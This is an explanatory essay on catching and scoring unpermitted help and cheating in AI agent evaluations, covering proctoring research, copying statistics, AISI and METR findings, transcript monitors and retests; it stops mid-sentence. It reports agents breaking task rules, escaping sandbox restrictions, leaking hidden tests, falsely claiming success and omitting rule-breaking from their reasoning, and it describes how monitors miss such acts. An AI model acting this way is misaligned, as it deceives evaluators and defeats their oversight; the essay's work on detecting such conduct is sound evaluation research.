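People score modestly higher on ability tests, on average, when they are unsupervised. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues of 49 studies, which found a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, or 3 points on an IQ scale. The gap was larger when people could easily look up the answers online, and this was the only factor tested that made a significant difference.

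Cheating may not explain the whole gap, because people may also be less anxious when nobody is watching. In a study that Scherrer and colleagues also describe, Karim and colleagues randomly assigned 295 people to take tests with or without webcam recording. The unrecorded group did better on questions with searchable answers but no better on abstract puzzles. Lower anxiety should have helped with both, so looking things up is the more likely explanation.

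The studies in the meta-analysis date from 2001 to 2017, when people who cheated could use a search engine and perhaps ask a friend. A helper model can also solve many abstract puzzles, so an evaluator can't assume that a task is safe because its answer isn't online.

Watching people take a test may also catch few cheats. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues ran a controlled trial in which 30 computer science students took a test at home. Proctorio recorded webcam video, sound and keystrokes, and gave each student a suspicion score. The researchers had told six of the students to cheat by technical means of their choice, and the software flagged none of them. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who was cheating caught one, a student whom the software had locked out several times when she tried to switch screens. They also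 suspected one honest student.

Only six students cheated, so the trial can't show that the software never works. A system that caught 39% of such students would miss all six about 5% of the time. The students were also unusually skilled and could discuss their methods with one another.

The human reviewers relied heavily on the software. They watched a whole recording only if its suspicion score was above 30 out of 100, and spot-checked those at 20 or below. They found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the highlights. The reviewers were therefore likely to miss any cheat that the software missed. Evaluators who read only the transcripts flagged by an AI monitor have the same problem.

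Evaluators of AI agents also have some advantages over people who supervise student exams. A sandbox and a gateway can record every command and message outside the provider's own systems, while a laptop camera can't see a phone on a student's lap. An agent can also repeat a task without remembering its first attempt, which makes supervised retests much more informative than they are with students. One disadvantage is that copies of a model tend to give similar answers, so matching answers are weaker evidence of copying.

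### When answers match too often

Exam boards look for pairs of test-takers who give suspiciously similar answers. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, compared several statistics for this, using data from Colombian school exams. The most powerful of those that kept to their intended false-alarm rate was a version of Wollack's omega. For each question i, the examiner estimates πᵢ, the probability that the suspected copier would choose the other person's answer without copying. If the two share M answers, then

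ω = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)).

The statistic is the number of matches beyond what the examiner would expect by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the number of matches. A value above about 3.1 should occur by chance in roughly one honest pair in 1,000. But 50 test-takers make 1,225 pairs, so an examiner who compares them all should expect about one false alarm.

The result also depends on the estimates of πᵢ. For students, examiners have to infer them from a statistical model of how people of different abilities answer, but an evaluator can measure them directly by running the tested system many times in isolation. Suppose Model M and Model H give the same answer to 42 of 50 questions. If the chance of a match were 50% on each question, fewer than one honest run in a million would match at least that often. If isolated runs showed that the chance was 70%, about 2% of honest runs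 would, which would justify reading the transcript but not much more.

Examiners looking for copying learn more from shared wrong answers than from shared right ones, because two well-prepared students will agree on the right answers anyway. But unrelated AI models often share wrong answers too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

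Even for students, Romero and colleagues treat a high index as a warning, not proof. Colombia uses such an index to find exam rooms with many flagged students, and everyone in those rooms must retake the test under stricter supervision.

Planted wrong answers can make copying easier to recognise. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, subtly altered the images in multiple-choice questions to steer AI assistants towards randomly chosen wrong options. A student who copies an assistant throughout a 20-question assignment will reproduce many of these errors. Under their assumptions about how honest students answer, the method catches at least 95% of such copiers and falsely flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. It is not meant to catch students who copy only a few answers or check what the assistant tells them.

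Reusing those images might mislead an AI that was working honestly, so an evaluator could instead plant distinctive wrong answers where an AI would look only if it broke the rules, such as in a folder that the prompt puts off limits. An AI that submits one of these answers very probably copied it. This check can still miss unpermitted help, because a capable AI may notice that the planted answer is wrong.

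Unusual timing can also be a sign of unpermitted help. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes a statistic that picks out people whose test score and total testing time don't fit the general pattern. For an agent, the evaluator could compare success with the number of tokens used. If Model M usually needs 400,000 tokens to fix a certain bug and one run fixes it with 20,000, somebody should read that transcript, although M may just have been lucky.

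### AISI's study of rule-breaking agents

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, measured how often agents broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The agents had to find a hidden string by hacking into simulated systems. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. A language model monitor read the transcripts and labelled whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI gives no figure for the share of cheating that the monitor missed, and it treats the results as lower bounds.

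All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they did so in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The margin of error on the first figure is about 3 points, so the order of the three GPT models may be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a lot.

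The GPT models mostly attacked systems outside the target or searched the web for solutions, while the Claude models more often got around the sandbox's restrictions. Many of these shortcuts involve no helper, and some attempts fail, so the rates don't show how often unpermitted help raises a score. Hamin and Edelman give a closer measure, the share of CAISI's logs in which a model passed because it had looked up the solution. This was at least 0.3% on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, models passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of logs, but they did it by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, which requires no help.

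AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. They did not always admit it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. An evaluator who asks an agent to list its helpers should therefore expect omissions.

The models' written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, because it chooses when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In one run, Sol's reasoning included a check of whether a planned action would break the rules, and Sol then took a different forbidden action.

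*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained with faulty rewards. A monitor that read their reasoning failed mainly by missing cheating. On one task, a stronger monitor caught no more of it because the model rarely mentioned in its reasoning what it was doing. Reviewers need to see the agent's actions and the files it changed, as well as its reasoning.

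### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI also uses language models to review transcripts, and at first instructs them to flag too much. For example, it might tell them to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then check the flagged transcripts and refine the instructions. CAISI starts broadly because false alarms are easier to remove than a kind of cheating that no reviewer has flagged is to notice. The models give the number of each suspicious message so that people can find it quickly, and CAISI saves the human verdicts to test later versions of the review system.

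CAISI's reviewers did better with more context. At first they struggled to tell whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI added that information. They also raised false alarms about unusual but honest solutions to security puzzles, and became much more reliable once they could read the intended solution. CAISI found that concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore also helped. For the bug-repair evaluation, the examples to flag might include a call to any model other than M, a message from another run, and a file that neither the task nor the run created. The examples to ignore might include subagents started with the official tool and documentation read from the sandbox.

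CAISI runs several reviewer models on each transcript. When the models disagree, the cause is often an unclear rule that CAISI can rewrite. Combining their verdicts also gives a confidence score, which helps people decide which transcripts to read first.

A transcript contains text that the tested system wrote, so it may include instructions to the reviewer, whether intentional or not. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) marks all such text as untrusted before giving it to a monitor.

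Reviewers should also check what the test harness gave the model. The 2026 audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* found that the harness itself had supplied some of the answers. A reviewer who reads only the model's actions can miss this, because the model may have done nothing suspicious.

Publishing transcripts lets other people find what the first reviewers missed. SWE-bench's public logs allowed outsiders to work out later how much the git history loophole had affected its leaderboard. Evaluators who need to keep their tasks private can publish the logs for a representative sample of tasks.

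### Why many flags are wrong

As with tests of writing style, many of a monitor's flags will be wrong when few runs involve unpermitted help. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs involve such help, and the monitor flags 90% of those runs and 4% of the others. It would correctly flag 45 runs and wrongly flag 38, so about 46% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 45 | 5 | 50 |
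| Unaffected | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 83 flags, or about 54%, are correct. If an evaluator threw out every flagged run, nearly half of the discarded runs would be honest. If only 0.3% of runs were affected, the rate at which CAISI found looked-up solutions on Cybench, the same monitor would raise about 3 correct flags and 40 false ones, so only 6% would be correct. Someone therefore has to check each flag before it changes a score.

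A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more affected runs. Since people will check the flags, evaluators can generally use a lenient threshold. Reading 38 honest transcripts takes some time, but an affected run that nobody flags stays in the score.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure. An agent that is failing honestly may try strange things that look like cheating, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. A more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from failure. The rate is also uncertain when there are few honest runs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set its monitors to flag 2% of honest passes, but one benchmark had only 187 such passes, so the threshold depended on about four runs and the true false-alarm rate could be under 1% or over 5%.

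### Monitors related to the tested model

A monitor built on the tested model may share its mistakes. If the model misinterprets the rules as allowing it to read another run's files, a copy that reviews the transcript may make the same error. The monitor may also be lenient, as Wijk and colleagues warned about GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the July messages.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If they miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss

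p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of affected runs and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of those runs. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, and measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those correlations, both monitors would miss 4.2% of affected runs if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. A second monitor is worth having either way, and choosing one from another family improves the result by less than one percentage point.

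Their measurements support this. With that type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same one. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they were related. But the 15 models were judging fixed factual claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work, as a monitor does.

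Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. If several reviewer models agree that a run is clean, they may all have missed the same unpermitted help.

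An evaluator should choose monitors mainly by how many known cases of unpermitted help they catch. If two monitors are equally accurate, the one from a different developer than the tested AI's is safer, partly because AI judges favour their own outputs, according to earlier research cited by Gorbett and colleagues.

### Estimating how many cases the monitor missed

To find out how much a monitor misses, the evaluator can plant runs in which the tested AI gets help that wasn't permitted. For the bug-repair evaluation, they might let Model H help in 50 extra runs, through a shared file, a message or an additional model call. They then remove anything that identifies these runs as planted and mix the transcripts with the real ones. The people who check the flags shouldn't know which runs were planted.

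If the monitor flags 45 of the 50, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If people also confirm 45 of its flags on the real runs, the best estimate of the number of affected runs is 45 / 0.9 = 50. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number of affected runs could be from about 47 to 58.

This works only if the planted help resembles real unpermitted help. It is much easier to catch M pasting H's answer word for word than taking a hint and rewriting it. Detection rates also depend on the tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, monitors seemed better at catching some models than others, mostly because the models had cheated on different tasks. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught them about equally often. The evaluator should therefore plant help across the same range of tasks as in the real runs, and report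 a separate detection rate for each channel. Models built to hide their use of helpers can provide harder examples.

Planted runs can't reveal a channel that nobody thought of, so people also need to read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. In the example with 1,000 runs, 5 of the 917 unflagged runs are affected, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them more than half the time. If reviewers find nothing in 100 transcripts, up to 3% of the unflagged runs, or about 27, could still be affected. With 300 clean transcripts, the limit falls to about 1%.

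The evaluator can also estimate the total from the number of flags, before anyone has checked them:

share affected = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 5%, which is correct. But if the evaluator wrongly believed that the false-alarm rate was 6%, the estimate would fall to 2.7%. When affected runs are rarer than false alarms, the method is too sensitive to this error to use, and the evaluator has to rely on people reading transcripts.

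## Replicating the result with and without help

When logs and transcripts leave doubt about who did the work, the evaluator can repeat the test. People use the word "replication" for several procedures, which give evidence about different things:

- Regrading means running the scorer again on the saved output.
- Rerunning means giving the tested system the same tasks again under the same conditions.
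- Retesting means giving it new but equivalent tasks, which need the same ability and are about equally hard.

Regrading saved outputs checks the scorer, but it can't show whether the tested system or a helper did the work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran the scorers for 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times on the same saved outputs, and each task got the same verdict every time. Their regrading also turned 2 to 9 of each model's recorded passes into failures, so a scorer's verdicts can be consistent and still differ from the recorded scores.

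If Model M repairs 60% of the bugs again in a rerun, the ability to repair them may come from M, its helpers, the files they can reach, or some combination, because the rerun includes any help that is still available. New tasks rule out answers that M memorised or found in a leaked file, but a helper that solved the old tasks can probably solve the new ones too. To find out what M can do by itself, the evaluator has to retest it without the helper.

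### Why identical reruns differ

Before interpreting a drop in results after removing help, the evaluator needs to know how much results vary between runs with the same setup. Sediqin and colleagues reran 50 tasks five times with each of five models. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent configuration finished in some runs but not in others.

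One cause is the randomness in how a model picks each token, which a setting called temperature controls. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens, and small differences grew. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

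Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, did not remove this variation. It also changed what the evaluation measured, since one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

Much of the variation that remains at temperature zero comes from the provider's servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change which token scores highest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced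 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, their method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Evaluators can use the method on models they run themselves but not on closed models they access through a provider.

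Live web pages and search engines also change. When Chen and colleagues changed only the search tool, GPT-5's score rose by 14 points. An unannounced update to a search engine could therefore plausibly affect scores as much as a new model.

Helpers are harder to track because a provider can update one without changing its name. Sediqin and colleagues counted 19 recorded passes for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 37 for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference may partly reflect the settings, since these were public leaderboard submissions. If Model H improved that much between two tests of M and H together, their combined score could rise a lot without any change in M.

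Some agents score much more consistently. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and it got the same score every time on 48 of them. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a scorer can give quite different attempts the same mark. M might fix a bug alone in one run and with H's help in the next, and both runs would pass. The evaluator should therefore compare the logs of repeated runs as well as their scores.

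### What to freeze and what to record

| Part of the test | Freeze | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Version, settings and token budget | Name the service returned, date, and seed if available |
| Helpers | A local copy, if the weights are public | Version, and every question and answer |
| Web | A saved document collection and one search tool | Every page the agent opened |
| Sandbox and harness | Software versions and starting files | A digest of each |
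| Scorer | Code, test files and any judge model | Its output for every run |

A saved collection can now be large. *CORE* (2026) tested search agents on three fixed collections, the largest with about 553 million documents.

An evaluator can't freeze a closed helper. Saving H's answers and replaying them to M in later runs works only if M sends the same questions, and runs diverge too early for that. A better approach is to run the conditions with and without help over the same days, in random order. If the provider updates H halfway through, or its servers get busier, both conditions will then include runs from before and after the change, and the evaluator can check whether the effect of help differs between the two periods.

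### The supervised retest

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants who take tests at home. In 2006, Tippins and colleagues proposed several ways to combine unsupervised and supervised testing. *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications* (Aguado, Vidal and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them. The employer can give everyone who passes at home a full supervised test, or give them a short one and extend it only for those whose results don't match their results at home.

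To decide whether two results match, Guo and Drasgow (2010) proposed the statistic

Z = (θᵤ − θᵥ) / √(SEᵤ² + SEᵥ²).

Here θᵤ and θᵥ are the estimates of the applicant's ability from the unsupervised and supervised tests, and the SEs are their standard errors, which measure how imprecise the estimates are. If an applicant's estimate falls from 1.8 to 0.5, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4, then Z = 1.3 / 0.447 ≈ 2.9. About 1% of honest applicants would exceed 2.32, so this applicant needs further testing. A fall to 1.0 would give Z ≈ 1.8, which is weaker evidence.

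Aguado and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the test on 954 applicants for jobs in Spain, who had answered 30 English grammar questions at home and then 10 under supervision. The test flagged 132 of them (13.8%). If everyone had been honest, it would have been expected to flag about 10. Another 20 supervised questions cleared only five of the 132. The flagged applicants had also taken almost six seconds longer per supervised question than their scores from home predicted, as would be expected if the questions were too hard for them.

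Other employers have found less cheating. In *Two-step testing in employee selection*, Nye, Do and colleagues retested 856 applicants on perceptual speed and found no evidence of it. A speed test may leave little time to consult anyone, whereas a friend or a website can easily help with grammar. AI evaluators should also expect retests to be most informative on tasks where a helper would be useful.

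A short retest gives an imprecise estimate. In simulations by Aguado and colleagues, the modified test caught 13% to 60% of cheats who had raised their ability by one unit, on a scale where most people fall between −2 and 2. Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020) compared five statistics for 10-question retests in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, and found that one designed for small samples caught more cheats than the Z-test. With an AI, the evaluator can usually avoid this imprecision by repeating the whole test.

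A drop can also have innocent causes. Aguado and colleagues mention changes in anxiety, motivation and practice, which matter less for an AI that starts each run afresh. They also mention regression to the mean, which applies to AIs as well. Employers retest only people who did well, and some of them were lucky the first time.

Retesting only the tasks that M had passed would mislead an evaluator, because some passes would not repeat even if M kept the same help. In the Terminal-Bench data, 68 of 180 recorded passes did not hold in all five runs, even though nobody had taken anything away from the agents. The evaluator should therefore retest every task, including the failures, or rerun the passed tasks both with and without help and compare the new results.

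The retest should differ from the original test only in the help available. If the evaluator removes the helper by cutting off web access, the tested model may also lose documentation it needs, and the drop in score will then reflect both losses. The model working alone should also have as many tokens as it and the helper had together. If a supposedly sealed sandbox still lets the model reach the helper, the score may not drop at all.

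### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose M attempts 100 tasks twice, starting from clean files each time. It can consult H in one attempt but not in the other.

| | Solved without help | Not solved without help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with help | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Not solved with help | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The score is 60% with help and 42% without. McNemar's test, which statisticians use for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the 32 tasks where the two attempts disagree. If help made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The statistic is

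(25 − 7)² / (25 + 7) = 324 / 32 ≈ 10.1.

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a split as uneven as 25 to 7 only about 0.2% of the time, so help almost certainly made a difference.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because the same tasks are hard in both conditions. The drop is 18 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10.5 points. With a separate sample of 100 tasks for each condition, the margin would be about 13.6 points, and the evaluator would need nearly 170 tasks per condition to match the paired margin. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model under two conditions.

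If M memorised the answers in training, it will do well on identical tasks both with and without help, and the drop will be too small. The evaluator can instead write pairs of equivalent tasks, for example by planting the same type of bug in two different programs, and choose at random which one M attempts with help. McNemar's test then works on pairs instead of single tasks. The evaluator can check that the paired tasks are equivalent by running both versions under the same condition and comparing the scores. Results on less closely matched pairs will differ more often by chance, which reduces the precision gained by pairing.

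Detecting a smaller effect takes more tasks. If about a third of the tasks give different results in the two conditions, as they do here, the evaluator needs roughly 240 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, and about 1,000 for a 5-point drop. Repeating each task helps less than adding new ones. In an example by Miller where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds. With several attempts per task, the evaluator should average each task's results within each condition, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the margin of error from those differences. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of analysis.

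The 18-point drop shows that M's score depends on help, but not that the help was forbidden. The drop would be the same if H were a permitted subagent. To decide whether M broke a rule, the evaluator needs the written rules and the log of the original runs. A drop in a later experiment doesn't prove that M consulted H in those runs, though it shows how much M could have gained by doing so.

The lack of a clear drop doesn't prove independence either. Suppose M solved 14 tasks only with help and 7 only without. McNemar's statistic would be 49 / 21 ≈ 2.3, which could easily be due to chance. But the difference would be 7 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so help might still be adding as much as 16 points. The evaluator should report that range instead of saying that help had no effect.

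### Questioning the system about its solution

To check whether M did the work itself, an evaluator can ask it to explain the result right after the run, with every helper cut off. For a bug repair, the evaluator could ask why the original code failed, which other fixes M considered, and what would happen if the input were empty. If M can't explain why its patch works, the evaluator has a reason to examine the log more closely.

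A good explanation is much weaker evidence, because explaining a solution is usually easier than finding it. M can read H's patch, work out what it does and describe it convincingly. The evaluator can measure this problem by giving H's patch to a copy of M that has never worked on the task and asking it the same questions. If the copy answers as well as M did, the questions can't distinguish understanding a solution from having found it.

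Agents also misreport whether they succeeded. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' final messages with regraded results on 97 tasks. Claude Opus 5 falsely reported success on 17 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55, though about half of Sonnet's false claims were milder exaggerations. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents knew their reports were wrong.

Sediqin and colleagues also traced where the answers came from. In 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 recorded passes, the correct values appeared without any calculation that could have produced them. This doesn't prove that another AI supplied them, but it suggests asking the model to recalculate them from the original data. Tracing alone isn't enough, because a model could probably evade it just by pasting a helper's answer into a script. When the researchers planted correct answers in honest runs, their method flagged 36 of the 38 that had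 no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 that a program had written out.

Changing the problem is more informative than asking for an explanation. The evaluator might alter one requirement so that the submitted patch no longer works, then ask M to adapt it in a sealed sandbox. M may still benefit from having seen H's approach, so a new, equivalent task is better evidence of what M can do alone.

### When runs share information

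The calculations so far assume that one task's result doesn't affect another's. That assumption fails if agents exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, or find files from earlier runs. If one agent in a group finds a trick and tells the rest, 20 passes may reflect a single discovery.

Suppose an evaluator has n runs in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that one run's result gives no information about another's, and 1 means that all the runs in a group always get the same result. The effective sample size, or the number of independent runs that would give equally precise evidence, is

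n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 400 runs in groups of 20 and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 400 / 6.7 ≈ 60. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is then about 13 points, compared with about 5 for 400 independent runs.

Adding runs to the same groups barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling each group to 40 runs raises the total to 800 but the effective size only to 63. Splitting the original 400 runs into groups of two would raise the effective size to 308. If all the runs can reach the same message board, they form one group, and the evaluator can't estimate a margin of error from them.

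Miller's clustered standard errors make the same correction directly from the results, without assuming equal groups or a known r. For each pair of runs in a group, the evaluator multiplies one run's distance from the average score by the other's. Summing these products over all ordered pairs, so that each pair counts twice, gives

SE_clustered = √(SE² + sum of products / n²),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. If runs in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When every group has m runs and the correlation is r, the formula reduces to SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r), which is why the two methods agree. The correction can be large even when nobody has cheated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The test's 9,622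 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group, because a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the next. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks and found that 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks. With r = 0.78, the 435 runs give about as much information as 106 independent runs. An evaluator who treated them all as independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

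An evaluator whose runs may have shared information should group them by the channel they could all reach, such as a server, an account or a results folder. If runs of the same task fall into different channel groups, the evaluator can merge those groups or use a method that accounts for grouping by both task and channel. Clustering the runs this way corrects only the margin of error. If agents raised their scores by sharing answers, the average is still too high, and the evaluator has to rerun the tasks in isolation to find out by how much.

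## Scoring affected runs and reporting the result

Once reviewers have confirmed which runs involved unpermitted help, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Suppose Model M attempts 200 bug repairs, with one run each. It fails 60 and passes 110 with no sign of unpermitted help. It also passes the other 30, but the log shows that in those runs it read other runs' patches in a results folder that the evaluator had left open by mistake. M's score is 55% if the evaluator counts those 30 runs as failures and 70% if they count as passes.

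### Four treatments and what each assumes

To measure what M can do alone, the evaluator needs to know how M would have done on the 30 tasks without the patches. Nobody observed that, so each treatment relies on an assumption.

| Treatment | Assumption about the 30 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | M would have failed all of them | 110/200 = 55% |
| Count as successes | M would have passed all of them | 140/200 = 70% |
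| Discard | M would have passed them at the same rate as the rest | 110/170 ≈ 64.7% |
| Rerun with the folder closed | M's new results show what it would have done the first time | 122/200 = 61%, if 12 pass |

Counting the runs as failures needs no assumption if the claim is about how often M repairs bugs while obeying the rules. But 55% probably understates M's ability, because M may have copied a patch for a bug it could have fixed itself. Counting the runs as successes makes sense only for someone who will use M with the same kind of help available.

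Discarding the runs is neutral only if the affected tasks are as easy for M as the others. Agents may be more likely to look for help with tasks they can't do, as they apparently were in OpenAI's July incident. If M behaved similarly, 64.7% is too high. An evaluator who discards runs should list the affected tasks, so that readers can check whether other models also score poorly on them.

Only a rerun provides new evidence. The evaluator should close the route M used and change nothing else. They should review the new transcripts too, because M may find another route, and count the first new result, because repeating a task until M passes would inflate the score.

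Failed runs can be affected too. M might have copied a wrong patch for a bug it could have fixed alone. If 10 of the 60 failures involved unpermitted help, M's unaided score could be as high as 150/200, or 75%. The evaluator should therefore rerun affected failures as well as affected passes.

The choice of treatment can also change which model scores higher. Suppose Model N has 122 clean passes, 4 affected passes and 74 failures. N beats M by 61% to 55% if affected runs count as failures, but M wins by 70% to 63% if they count as successes. Evaluators should therefore choose the treatment before they see any results.

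### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a result that depends on how affected runs are scored. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

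According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. To get a time horizon from such results, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

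METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Neither case involved a helper, but an evaluator faces the same problem in scoring them as in scoring runs that did.

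| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

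Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. Short tasks provide little information about that length. If b is 1, for example, the curve predicts that a model with a 71-hour horizon will pass 90% of eight-hour tasks and one with a 270-hour horizon will pass 97%, an expected difference of less than one pass in ten tasks.

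That is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times the lower end. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, with the upper end less than five times the lower.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks, and the middle one is too uncertain. The lowest has a narrower interval, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. All three also depend on how much cheating METR detected. METR adds that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different estimates.

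In assessing risk, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence about a model that might depart from it, and the benchmark scores could have similar problems with cheating.

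Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would have provided better evidence. But the evaluator would have to find and fix each loophole first, and a model that cheats this often might well find new ones.

### Anthropic's BrowseComp correction

The way affected runs are scored matters much less when there are few of them. After Anthropic found that its team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached 11 BrowseComp answers by unintended routes, it blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got 8 right, so Anthropic lowered the score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

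BrowseComp has 1,266 problems, so the original score corresponds to 1,099 correct answers. The rerun removed three:

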